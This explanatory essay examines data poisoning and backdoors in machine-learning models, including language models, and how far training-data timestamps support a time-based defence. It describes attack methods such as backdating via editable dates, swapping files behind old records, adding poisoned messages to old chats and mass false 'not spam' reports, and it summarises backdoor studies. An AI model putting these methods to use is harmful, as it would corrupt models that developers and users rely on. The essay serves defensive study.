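# How training data gets its dates, and how far those dates can be trusted

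## What a training sample's date records

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training data, which consists of examples such as web pages, captioned photos or messages sent through an app. Each example is a training sample. Developers of large models gather most of their samples from the public web, in quantities too large for any staff to read. This gives attackers a chance to poison the data, which means inserting, altering or removing training data to change the model's behaviour. Some attacks only make the model less accurate, while others plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally unless its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an odd phrase in a text or a faint pattern in an image.

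An outsider can implant lasting behaviour in a model just by placing content on the web, according to the review of earlier work in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied one way to do this, by writing comments on other people's web pages. They simulated the comments instead of posting them, and estimated that a small fraction of attempts would survive crawling, text extraction and quality filtering and end up in a training set.

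### Why a defender might count time

Most defences work on the samples or on the model. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that filter out suspicious samples before training, limit the influence of bad samples during training, or look for damage in the finished model. Designers typically assume a limit on how many samples the attacker controls. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, object that this limit can be 0.1% of the dataset or less, and that in many settings nothing holds an attacker to it. An attacker can always post more samples on the web, or pose as many people on a service that learns from its users.

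Attackers may not need many samples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. It is hard to say what limit would be safe, because a defence that tolerates 0.1% would in theory cover this attack, but someone who can put up 250 pages can put up 25,000 with a little more scripting.

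An attacker can post a million items in a day, but none dated earlier than the day the attack starts. Wang and Feizi therefore measure an attack by its earliness (how long before the end of data collection the earliest poisoned sample falls) and its duration (the time from the earliest poisoned sample to the latest). They built a defence whose guarantee holds for any number of poisoned samples, provided the attack is short enough and the dates are accurate, which depends on where the dates come from.

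### One photo, six dates

Take an invented case: a photo of a harbour with a one-line caption.

| Event | Date in the example | Who writes the date |
|---|---|---|
| The camera takes the photo | 14 June 2015 | The author, through the camera's clock |
| The author uploads it to a photo site | 2 July 2015 | The platform |
| A news site embeds it in an article | 9 March 2018 | The publisher |
| A crawler saves the article's page | 21 May 2019 | The collector |
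| Researchers add the link and caption to a dataset | November 2021 | The dataset's builders |
| A developer downloads the image for training | 4 February 2023 | The developer |

The first date is a creation time. Digital cameras write it into the image file in a standard block of metadata called Exif. The standard, from the Japanese electronics industry association JEITA, has one field for when the picture was taken and another for when the image was stored as digital data. The two match for a photo from a digital camera but can differ by decades for a scan of an old print. The standard allows either field to be blank, and before 2016 it had no field for the time zone. Nothing in the file proves that the camera's clock was right, and anyone who has the file can change the dates with ordinary software. The *EXIF data FAQ* from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, warns that some programs drop the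 metadata altogether when they export a photo.

An upload date starts out more reliable because the platform's server writes it. A former Flickr employee explained in Laughing Meme's *Flourishes, Craftsmanship, Dates, History, and Flickr* (2011) that the upload date records what the system did, while the taken date is for people to edit. Flickr would accept a taken date centuries before photography, but not an upload date before the day the member joined. That rule limits how early the upload date can be but doesn't fix it, and Flickr's help page now explains how owners can edit both fields. So to know who controls a date that a platform wrote, one also has to know who may overwrite it.

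The publication date comes from the news site, either as text on the page or in a machine-readable field. It dates the article, which can contain much older material. Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026), in *DHPLT*, chose not to use publication dates when they assembled dated text collections in 41 languages. They point out that a page published in 2024 can contain text from 2001, and that parsing the many ways sites mark up dates would take immense effort. In the harbour example, the article was published nearly three years after the upload.

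The collector sets the crawl date, not the photographer or the news site. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Many crawlers store the results in a common archive format, described in *The WARC Format 1.0* from IIPC, a consortium of national libraries and the Internet Archive. Every record in this format must carry a date, defined as the instant the capture began.

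The last two steps are easy to confuse. *TiC-CLIP* (2023) built its dated image collection from Common Crawl, a large public archive of crawled pages. It extracted image addresses and captions from the archived pages, downloaded the images from those addresses, and tagged each image with the crawl batch its link came from. This gave samples from 2014 to 2022 a date accurate to the month. That date applies to the page that held the link. The image was downloaded later, and the date does not show what the address contained in between. In the harbour example, the gap between crawl and download is almost four years.

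A collector can keep the gap small by requesting new items often. WordPress' *Provider API* documentation describes an hourly job for an image catalogue that requests the last hour's uploads from Flickr, with the dates each image was taken and uploaded. Such a collector can record when it first retrieved an item and compare this with the platform's date. A large difference would be a reason for suspicion.

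### What a date bounds

A crawl date of 21 May 2019 shows that the page existed on that day, but not when it was created. Fedorova and colleagues call the crawl date an upper boundary on the creation date, because text saved in 2015 cannot have been written later but may be far older. They acknowledge that the latest of the three periods in their collection therefore contains some documents from the earlier two, while the earliest cannot contain anything from the later ones.

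For a defender this is a convenient kind of error. The danger is a new item that looks old. If the collector's clock is honest and the date belongs to the content actually saved, a crawl date can make an old item look new but never the reverse. The cost is that some harmless old material ends up among the recent samples, where a cautious defender trusts it less. (How late crawl dates tend to run is a matter of measurement, and the section on Common Crawl takes it up.)

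It is much harder to show that an item did not exist before a certain day than to show that it existed by then. If a photo has an upload date of 2 July 2015, that shows at best that one copy reached one platform that day. The same photo may already have been on the photographer's own site for weeks. Its absence from earlier crawls is also weak evidence, since no crawler visits everything.

### Address and content

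Collectors who gather data continuously often rely on a first-seen date, the earliest time they recorded an item. The meaning of that date depends on how they decide whether two sightings are of the same item.

One method dates text by when the collector first visited its web address. If that was in 2015, everything found there later is also dated 2015, although the date shows only that something was at the address by then. When a stranger comments on a ten-year-old article, for example, the address stays the same, so its first-seen date is ten years too early for the new words. The attack that Graf and colleagues simulated would therefore get old dates, with no extra effort, from any collector who used this method.

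The other method identifies a file by its content, usually with a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, a change to any byte gives a different one, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. A collector can keep a list of fingerprints with dates and later check whether a file is exactly the one seen before. The fingerprint itself contains no date, so the date is only as reliable as the collector's list.

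The web archive format files each captured page under its target address. A record may also carry a hash, though the standard leaves this optional. The standard distinguishes a hash of the whole record from a hash of the payload, which for a web page means the page without the headers that the server sends with it. The payload hash is better for checking whether a page has changed, because the headers can differ between two visits to an identical page.

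Dating a sample by its content avoids the problem of inherited dates but has a milder problem, which is that any change to the bytes makes old content count as new. A photo counts as new if someone resizes it or saves it again at a different quality, and so does an article if the publisher corrects one comma. These errors are on the safe side because they make dates too late, but on pages that change with every visit, they can make nearly everything look recent.

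### Birth dates and partial reliability

A defence needs one date per sample, which Wang and Feizi call the birth date and define as the time when the sample becomes available for collection. They write a sample as (x, y, t), where x is the input, y is its label and t is the birth date. They suggest taking t from the creation time in a company's own records, the upload date on a third-party site, or the first-seen date in continuous collection. The upload date fits the definition best for the harbour photo. A collector who knew the photo only from the crawled article would instead record 21 May 2019, nearly four years after the upload.

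Their defence rests on what they call the partial reliability of birth dates: the attacker cannot directly set them. Stated exactly, if the attack starts at time t₀ and ends at t₁, then every sample that the attacker inserts or removes satisfies

t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁.

The first half rules out poisoned samples dated before the attack began, and the second half rules out those dated after it ended. The word "partial" matters because attackers can still influence the date by choosing which day to post.

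The two halves can fail separately. Suppose an attacker starts posting pages in March and stops in April, but the crawler first arrives in June. The pages are then dated June, so the second half fails even though nobody has falsified anything. A defender can fix this by treating the attack as still running in June, but must then withstand a longer attack.

The first half has a less obvious weakness because removed samples also count. If an attacker in 2024 persuades a site to delete a photo from 2015 before the collector has copied it, the attacker has removed a sample with a 2015 birth date. The assumption fails here even though every date is correct. The deletion affects a collector who kept only a link to the photo, but not one who saved a copy in 2015.

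### Four ways to interfere

Backdating gives an item a date earlier than the time it became available. It violates the first half of the assumption and is the most direct threat to a defence that relies on time, because it lets a newcomer place samples in years that the defender considers safe. Backdating is possible wherever the author can edit the date, and the camera's date is the clearest example.

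Postdating gives an item a date later than the time it became available. This can help an attacker evade a defender who assumes that attacks are brief and so expects all the poisoned items to have dates close together. The attacker can work for one week and spread the items' dates over the following year. Slow crawling can produce the same spread by accident.

A file can be replaced without changing its date. In *What happens when you replace a photo on Flickr?*, alexwlchan uploaded an image in February 2024 and swapped the file several times, the last time some months later. The photo kept its ID and original posting date. A code in the photo's record and a last-update time did change, but any edit changes that time, and the site's own pages showed no sign of the swap. A poisoned image placed this way has a genuine old date that the platform recorded for a different picture. Comparing the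 file with a fingerprint from the time of posting will catch the swap, but checking the date field more carefully will not.

The fourth method is to remove an item so that it reappears later. Wang and Feizi give the example of an attacker who blocks a clean upload and later inserts the same sample. The content and the new date are both genuine, but the sample has moved from, say, March to June. Their model treats this as a removal dated March and an insertion dated June, which both fall within the attacker's active period if the attack was under way by March. The attacker can therefore shift a clean sample forward in time without breaking the assumption, but the March date still counts towards how early the attack began.

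## The HuffPost experiment on dates as a defence

Wang and Feizi wanted to see how much protection accurate dates could give. They built a system that sorts headlines from HuffPost, an American news site, into categories such as politics or travel, and worked out how long an attack it could withstand. Each headline had a publication date.

### Earliness and duration

Divide the time over which a developer collects data into T equal periods, such as months, and number them from 1 to T. Now compare the dataset the developer would have collected without an attack with the dataset the developer really has. Any sample that appears in only one of them counts as poisoned. An edited sample therefore counts twice, as the removal of the old version and the insertion of the new one. If the earliest poisoned sample has a birth date in period t_first and the latest in period t_last, then

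earliness = T − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1.

Suppose collection has run for 71 months and the poisoned samples are dated from month 60 to month 63. The earliness is 12 months and the duration is 4. Both stay the same if the attacker adds another million samples to month 61. If collection continues for another year without further attacks, the earliness grows to 24 months but the duration stays at 4. A limit on duration can therefore cover a short attack that began too long ago for a limit on earliness to cover.

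### A vote among periods

Wang and Feizi call their defence temporal aggregation. The developer trains one classifier per period, using the data from that period and the n − 1 periods before it. The latest k classifiers each vote on the category of a new headline, and the category with the most votes wins. A fixed order of the categories settles ties. With monthly periods, n = 1 and k = 24, each of the last 24 months has its own classifier, trained only on that month's headlines.

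Earlier voting defences typically split the training data into parts without regard to time and train a classifier on each part, so one poisoned sample can affect only one vote or a few. Their guarantees are therefore stated as a number of poisoned samples. When the data is split by date, much the same argument gives a guarantee stated in terms of time.

Maintaining the defence takes modest resources when the classifiers are small. Wang and Feizi point out that the developer trains one new classifier at the end of each month and keeps the old ones. Keeping the old ones also matters for security because of backdating.

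### Why the guarantees hold

An attack can affect a classifier only if a poisoned sample falls in one of the periods the classifier learned from. If an attack has earliness E, all its samples fall in the last E periods, so earlier classifiers learn from the same data they would have had without the attack. If training is repeatable, with any random choices fixed in advance, the same data always produce the same classifier, so at most the newest E votes can change.

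The proof then assumes the worst, which is that the attacker controls all of those votes and gives them to the strongest rival category. Let a(y) be the number of votes for category y among the untouched classifiers. A prediction of y is safe against every attack of earliness E if, for every other category z,

a(y) − a(z) ≥ E.

The difference must be strictly greater than E if z would win a tie. The number of poisoned samples doesn't appear in this condition, because a classifier trained on even one already counts as lost. Nor does n appear, because raising it from one month to six only extends a classifier's training data further back, not forward into the attack.

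The value of n does matter for duration, because an attack that lasts L periods can affect L + n − 1 classifiers in a row. The last poisoned period remains in the training data of the next n − 1 classifiers. The same inequality applies with L + n − 1 in place of E, but it has to hold for every position that run of classifiers could take in the vote.

For example, suppose there are nine classifiers with n = 1, numbered from oldest to newest, and all vote for politics except number 8, which votes for travel. An attack of earliness 4 can take over numbers 6 to 9, which leaves five votes for politics against at most four for travel, so the prediction holds. An attack that lasts four periods could instead take over numbers 1 to 4. Travel would then win by five votes to four, because number 8 already votes for it. The prediction is therefore guaranteed up to an earliness of 4 but only up to a duration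 of 3. If each classifier learned from three periods instead of one and the votes stayed the same, the guaranteed duration would fall to 1.

### The results on headlines

The dataset held 191,939 headlines in 41 categories, spread over 71 months. Wang and Feizi simulated a service that collects data continuously and replaces its model at regular intervals. They used 91,329 of the headlines as test items. The baseline classified 54.09% of these correctly, compared with about 2.4% for a random guess among 41 categories.

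With n = 1 and k = 24, a sizeable share of the predictions was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. No simulated attack was needed, since anyone who has the 24 votes can check the inequality by counting. These figures are also close to the maximum possible with 24 votes. Even if all 24 classifiers agree, an attacker who controls 13 of them can outvote the rest, so no prediction can be safe beyond an earliness of 12 months. As a rule, a guarantee against attacks of a given age requires at least twice that much dated history.

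The classifiers agreed often, which is encouraging given how little data each was trained on. An average month contains about 2,700 headlines, or 66 per category. The task probably made agreement easier, because travel headlines look much the same from one year to the next. The defence would do worse where the right answer changes. If a new politician becomes famous this month, only the newest classifier will have been trained on the name, and the older ones can outvote it for up to a year. The vote can't distinguish a real change in the world from an attack, because both appear first in the newest data.

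A prediction is "safe" here if the theorems guarantee that an attack within the limits cannot change it, but it may be wrong even without an attack.

### What backdating costs

All of this assumes that an attacker can control a sample's birth date only by choosing when to act. Wang and Feizi do not work out what happens if the attacker can backdate samples to a limited extent, but the answer follows from their definitions.

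If all nine classifiers again use n = 1 and vote for the same category, an attacker can change four votes and that category still wins by five to four. A fifth changed vote would make it lose, so the guarantee holds up to an earliness of 4. If the attacker has been active for the last two periods, T − 1 and T, the earliness with honest dates is 2 and the prediction is safe. But if the attacker can backdate samples by three periods, the earliest poisoned sample can carry a date in period T − 4. That raises the earliness to 5, which is beyond the guarantee, even though the attacker has been active for only two periods.

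| Periods since the attack began | Greatest possible backdating | Earliness | Worst-case vote | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 to 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 to 5 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 to 5 | No |

In general, if an attack began a periods before the end of collection (counting the current one) and the attacker can backdate by at most b periods, then

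earliness ≤ a + b.

If an attacker can backdate data by up to b periods, a guarantee that reaches an earliness of E therefore covers only attacks that began no more than E − b periods ago. For the HuffPost predictions that were safe up to 8 to 11 months, possible backdating of three months would reduce this to 5 to 8 months, and with possible backdating of a year, no attack would be covered. Backdating and postdating can both lengthen the duration measured from the dates. If the attacker is active for d periods and can also postdate by up to p periods, that duration can be as long as d + b + p.

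The defender has to round backdating up to whole periods, because moving an item back by an hour can carry it from the first of March into February. With monthly periods, allowing for an hour of backdating can mean losing a month. Shorter periods would reduce the loss but leave each classifier with less data.

b is the greatest backdating an attacker could achieve, not the average error of the dates. A source whose dates are right 99.9% of the time offers no guarantee if the attacker can get their samples into the remaining 0.1%. Honest mistakes in the dates of clean samples don't weaken the guarantee. A clean headline with the wrong month goes into the wrong classifier whether or not anyone attacks, so it may lower accuracy, but it doesn't help the attacker. The usual check, which counts date errors in a random sample, therefore measures something a defender doesn't really need to know.

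Replacing or deleting content also counts towards b. If an attacker can swap the file behind a ten-year-old record, or delete a ten-year-old item before the developer copies it, b is ten years.

Keeping the old classifiers helps here. Suppose the developer trained March's classifier at the end of March and has not changed it since. A sample that arrives in June with a March date cannot get into that classifier. If June's classifier also excludes the sample because it is dated March, the sample has no effect at all. The developer is in effect relying on when the data arrived, and b is zero. But if a developer builds all 24 classifiers at once from an archive whose dates someone else assigned, or rebuilds them later to use a better model, every backdated sample goes into the classifier the attacker chose. Saving a copy of each month's data at the time would prevent this for rebuilds but not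 for the first build.

### What the headline data took for granted

Conditions in the test were close to ideal, because HuffPost supplied every date and an outside attacker could not edit them. The experiment measured what a defender gains if the dates are right, not how often they are right elsewhere. A collector who gathers articles from thousands of sites has to use publication dates that the publishers control, and any of those publishers might be the attacker.

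HuffPost also supplied the categories, but in many other datasets somebody adds the labels long after the text appeared. The birth date should then refer to the text and label together, not just to the text. A question written in 2015 that a contractor answered in 2024 is a sample from 2024. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get their fine-tuning data (smaller, more specialised data used in later training) from outside contractors, whom an attacker could join. If developers dated such data by the age of the questions, an answer that the attacker wrote in 2024 to a 2015 question would be dated 2015.

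The more serious gap is that all 24 classifiers used the same encoder, a component that turns text into lists of numbers from which a classifier can learn. The encoder was RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of text from outside the dated stream of headlines. If an attacker had poisoned that text, all the classifiers could have shared the damage, and a vote among them would not have helped. The proofs are still correct, but they apply only to the training done after RoBERTa was built.

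Whether poison in a model's early training survives later training on clean data seems to depend on the case. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, it survived well. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and 0.1% of its early training text was poisoned. After three further stages of clean training, the backdoor still worked on between 10.5% and 92.7% of test prompts, depending on the kind of trigger. A prompt counted if the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts. Graf and colleagues tried to shift which of two things a model prefers, and much of the effect disappeared when they then trained the model to follow instructions. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and their larger ones less than 15%, whereas the backdoor grew stronger in larger models. Both studies tested complete language models, not headline classifiers, so they show only that one cannot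 assume the clean stage will repair the damage.

A defender could also use dates to protect the encoder, which is as safe as an old classifier in the vote if all of its training text dates from before the attack began. But that requires trustworthy dates for a large collection of web text, and an encoder old enough to be safe will not have been trained on recent words and names.

It is also unclear how far the method carries over to models that write text. The method has 24 classifiers vote on one of 41 categories, and there is no obvious way for language models to vote on a paragraph. Training a large language model from scratch every month, and running two dozen of them for each question, would also take far more compute than doing the same with small classifiers.

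### How many samples an attacker needs

In 2023, Wang and Feizi argued against counting poisoned samples on the grounds that an attacker can easily add more. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 showed that the number an attacker needs may be small and is hard to predict.

The best-known example comes from Souly and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that an attack needed a nearly constant number of documents, about 250, across model sizes. They trained 72 models in all, three for each setting, and some settings used half or twice the usual amount of clean text. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 260 billion tokens of training text for the largest model. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled output, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

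They also tested whether the share of poisoned data mattered once the number of poisoned samples was fixed. They took an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, halfway through its training, and continued the training with between 0.1% and 5% of the samples poisoned, this time to make the model switch from English to German after a trigger. At both low and high rates, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen so far. The same held when they fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

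Splitting the data among many voters doesn't add much protection against an attack that needs so few documents. Suppose each monthly classifier in a vote of 24 needed its own 250 poisoned documents. The attacker would need 3,250 documents to control 13 votes, which is hardly more trouble than producing 250. But the attack would also take 13 months unless the attacker could backdate documents.

However, 250 documents are not always enough. Souly and colleagues chose simple behaviours, did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic later training, and suggested that more complex behaviours might need more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* supports that suggestion for a backdoor that makes a model take an action instead of just producing odd text. In its experiments, 250 documents had no effect in models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents,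 the largest model took the action on 1.4% of prompts, and most of the smaller models tested at that level never took it. These were single runs, so the small percentages are uncertain.

For some kinds of harm the percentage does seem to be the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at general loss of quality instead of hidden behaviour. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text contained poison, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ approximately followed a power law,

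Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned fraction, and C and the exponent a vary with the size of the model and the length of training. If an attacker's contribution stays fixed while the dataset grows, ε shrinks and so does the harm. Graf and colleagues also measured their poison as a share of the text. In their smallest model, before any instruction training, raising the share a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, increased the shift in preference about sixfold, from 3.0 to 18.6 percentage points.

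In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists under an instruction to answer only in German, and every request for a list came from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists from requests without that name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

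Their explanation is that the model needs the clean examples as a contrast to learn that the name is what matters. Clarke and colleagues found the effect in several other settings, including a small image classifier, but only when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. With the total held at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all of them were. It still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

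This result and the finding that clean data make little difference can both be right, probably because the datasets in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments already contained the contrast that extra clean data would have supplied. Each dataset had as many harmful requests without the trigger, which the model was meant to refuse, as with it.

To set a safe number of poisoned samples, a developer would therefore have to know what behaviour the attacker wants and what the clean data look like. The guarantees of temporal aggregation don't depend on either, because they treat every classifier that the attack can reach as lost. This can make them very pessimistic. A single backdated headline in an old month counts as the loss of that month's vote, although in practice one headline would rarely change anything.

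### What later researchers did with the idea

Few researchers seem to have built on the temporal model. Most later work on provable defences cites it, if at all, as one entry in a list, and limits attackers by something other than dates. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) and *MIBP-Cert* (2024) both cite the paper, but their guarantees concern small changes to the training data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) considers an attacker who knows everything about the training process but can either alter each sample only by a limited amount or replace only a limited number of samples.

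One reason may be that dates are inconvenient. Most of the standard image datasets that researchers use to compare defences don't include them, whereas a limit on the number of samples can be simulated with any dataset. A guarantee that depends on trustworthy timestamps also raises the question of where they come from, which is hard to answer in a machine learning paper.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) respond most directly, in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. They call the temporal model the closest setting to their own, but object that its attacker poisons a fixed dataset all at once. In practice, many developers keep updating a model on user feedback, and an attacker among the users can watch how the model responds and adjust the next batch of poison. Earlier work had shown that such attackers can do more damage.

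In Bose and colleagues' own model, data points arrive one at a time, and the system updates itself after each. Every point has a fixed probability ε of coming from the attacker, who can see the system's complete state before choosing it. They derive an upper limit on the average damage any such attacker can do in the long run for two simple tasks, estimating an average and sorting items into two classes with a linear rule. They then use the limit to choose settings that trade some accuracy for robustness. The model has an advantage over a limit on duration because it allows for an attacker who never stops. But ε is again a share of the data, so the defender has to trust that the attacker cannot sign up enough accounts to exceed it.

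The objection weakens the earliness guarantee less than one might expect. The guarantee covers every possible set of poisoned samples in the last E periods, including one the attacker chose step by step while watching the model. It also covers side effects on honest users. If a poisoned model gives odd answers in April and its users react to them in May, their messages differ from what they would otherwise have written. The definition counts those messages as poisoned too, but they were still written after the attack began, so the earliness is unchanged.

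The duration guarantee is more fragile. An attacker may stop in April, but users keep reacting to the model for as long as the damage lasts, and their altered messages carry correct dates from May, June and July. A company that trains on its own users' messages could therefore face an attack that lasts much longer than the attacker was active, even if it records perfectly when each message came in.

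## Data a company collects from its own users

A company that trains on its own users' activity can record when each chat, click, rating or report reaches its server, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else's dates. But it often stores several timestamps for each record, and some of them come from the user's device.

### Device time and server time

Snowplow makes software that companies build into apps and websites to record what users do. Snowplow's *Timestamps* lists the times attached to each record, which it calls an event. The user's device supplies the times when it created and sent the event. The company's server adds the time it received the event, and another timestamp shows when the event entered the company's database.

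Devices may send events hours late, for example after a network outage, and their clocks may be wrong. Snowplow therefore estimates when the event really happened:

estimated creation time = time received − (time sent − time created).

If the clock is 20 minutes slow, both of the device's times are 20 minutes too early, so the error disappears in the subtraction. The method assumes that the clock's error stays the same between creation and sending, and that the event takes no time to travel.

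Suppose a user taps a button at 10:00 on 30 June on a phone that has no signal until 13:00. The phone's clock is 20 minutes slow.

| Case | Created (device) | Sent (device) | Received (server) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock stays slow | 30 June, 09:40 | 30 June, 12:40 | 30 June, 13:00 | 30 June, 10:00 |
| Phone corrects its clock while offline | 30 June, 09:40 | 30 June, 13:00 | 30 June, 13:00 | 30 June, 09:40 |
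| User falsifies the creation time | 1 April, 12:40 | 30 June, 12:40 | 30 June, 13:00 | 1 April, 13:00 |

The estimate is exactly right if the clock stays slow, and 20 minutes too early if the phone corrects it in between. A dishonest user can cause a much larger error by making the phone report that the event waited 90 days. The formula doesn't limit the wait, so the user can backdate the estimate as far as they like. They can also postdate it by reporting a creation time later than the sending time. None of this changes the received time, which the server records from its own clock.

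Snowplow also lets a company's tracking code supply an exact time, which replaces the estimate. If that code runs on the user's device, a dishonest user can enter a false time directly, without working out the subtraction.

Large errors can be accidental. GitLab's bug report *Tracking.rb sends wrong creation timestamp to snowplow* describes events with correct sent and received times but wrong creation times, because Snowplow expects times in milliseconds. If the program was sending seconds, as the proposed fix suggests, every recent event would appear to date from January 1970, and the formula's estimate would also fall in that month.

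For reports, Snowplow recommends the estimate. That suits a shop that wants to know when its customers browse, but a team that built a training set from the same tables would get dates that users can choose. The received time is safer for a defence that counts time. An event from a phone that was offline for a week will look a week too new, but that is a safer error than looking too old. The received time still depends on the company's control of its database, since an intruder or an employee with the right access could rewrite it.

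None of these timestamps shows when a record entered a training set, which may be much later. QuillBot, which makes writing software, explains in *When were the training data collected* that it typically uses data collected up to 24 months before a model's training begins. It keeps its small, hand-annotated datasets for longer because they cost more to produce. A company should also record the entry date, so it can prove that records added after a model was trained did not affect that model. But the entry date can't replace the received date, because all records added for the same training run have the same entry date.

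### Old chats with new messages

Unlike a click, a conversation can continue for months. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users of its chatbot, Claude, until 8 October 2025 to decide whether the company could train on their chats. The new terms covered only "new or resumed" chats and coding sessions on consumer accounts, not business ones. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, pointed out that Anthropic had previously trained on such data only if users switched the setting on. Under the new terms, users had to switch it off to opt out.

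If a user started a chat in January 2025 and never reopened it, the new terms don't apply to it. If the user instead allows training and adds a message in November, the terms do apply, and they seem to cover the January messages too. The whole chat should therefore get a November birth date, even though most of its words are from January.

A database may well date a chat by its first message. An attacker with an old account could then reopen a harmless chat from 2023 and add poisoned messages in 2026, which would be dated 2023. The server would have recorded the correct time for every message, but the database would have applied the first message's time to the whole chat.

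Dating each message separately solves only part of the problem, because a chatbot's reply depends on earlier messages, and a training sample usually includes some of them. Also, if a user rewrites a January message in November and the server keeps the original timestamp, the new text is wrongly dated January. A safer rule is to give each sample the latest time at which any part of it arrived or changed, including any rating the user gave. The drawback is that a single new message in a two-year-old chat, even a thank-you, makes the whole chat look new.

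Users can also remove data by deleting chats. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, but says it will not use a deleted chat for future training. An attacker can therefore remove old samples, though only from accounts they control. The same promise presumably covers any monthly copies the developer has saved, so the developer would have to remove deleted chats from those copies before training again.

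Anthropic has revised its privacy policy since then. The policy tracker ConductAtlas recorded versions that took effect on 8 July and 10 September 2026 (*Anthropic Privacy Policy*, 2026). It described the September changes as mainly a longer set of disclosures for users in South Korea.

### False "not spam" reports

Reliable server dates limit when an attacker can act, but not how much the attacker can do that day. Gmail, Google's email service, is a well-documented example because its spam filter has long learned from its users. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes how Google counted the spam and legitimate mail from each sender, based partly on users' clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Mail from a sender with a very bad record went straight to the spam folder.

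Many people rarely checked their spam folders, so honest "not spam" clicks were scarce. Spammers, though, had thousands of accounts. Google tried to stop automated sign-ups with puzzles that only humans could solve, but spammers got people to solve them, sometimes for pay and sometimes without knowing what the puzzles were for.

A decade later, *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how far any of them succeeded.

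This did not require anyone to falsify a date. A spammer who clicks a button in December cannot make Google's server receive the click in June. The sample should carry the date of the click, which supplies the label, rather than the date of the email. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, note that a sender controls everything in an email's content but cannot completely control when it arrives. An attacker has more control over the timing of a click, which they can choose almost exactly.

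How much the dates would help depends on how persistent the spammers are. If the four attempts were the only poisoning, they amount to an attack of a few months, and a vote among classifiers trained on data from different periods could in principle withstand it. But if a group tries again every winter, its attack lasts for years, even if the months in between are quiet.

Bursztein recommends measures that don't depend on dates. A company can limit how many examples each user contributes, or give less weight to each further report from the same user. It can also compare a new classifier with the previous one before releasing it, and test it on a fixed set of carefully chosen examples. Limiting each user's examples makes an attack more expensive, but Bursztein mentions black markets where people routinely sell accounts.

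### Slow poisoning of a traffic detector

Comparing each new model with the last one works best against a sudden change. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied an attacker who slowly changes the data used by a system that watches a large computer network for denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a victim with traffic.

The detector used principal component analysis, a method for finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. On Abilene, an American research network, four patterns were enough to describe normal traffic. The detector raised an alarm when too much of the traffic didn't fit them. Because traffic changes over time, each week the operator removed anything the current detector had flagged from the previous week's measurements and retrained the detector on the rest.

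An attacker who plans to flood a route can first send extra traffic along it in irregular bursts, so that the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal. In tests on real Abilene data, one week of these bursts raised the share of floods that escaped detection from 3.67% to 28%. The attacker increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% and could see only the traffic at the point where they entered the network.

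The slower version started with a little extra traffic and added more each week. With weekly growth of 5%, half the floods escaped detection after three weeks. A one-week attack needed a jump of about 18% to get as many past the detector. With weekly growth of 15%, more than 70% escaped after three weeks, although the detector at first rejected much more of the extra traffic than under slower growth. Rubinstein and colleagues used artificial traffic modelled on one real week for these tests, because the real data varied too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week.

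The dates were sound throughout, because the attacker could add traffic but could not delay or discard anyone else's, and did not falsify the network's measurements. But a three-week attack can affect more than three weeks of training data. Each detector filters the following week's measurements, so a poisoned detector can let bad data through or discard good data after the attack ends. Temporal aggregation's guarantee for short attacks would have to count those later weeks too.

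A detector trained before the attack began is clean, and it would be a better baseline than last week's if normal traffic did not also change. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that the detector cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. In the real Abilene data, even a one-week-old model could be unreliable, so one from three months earlier might raise alarms constantly.

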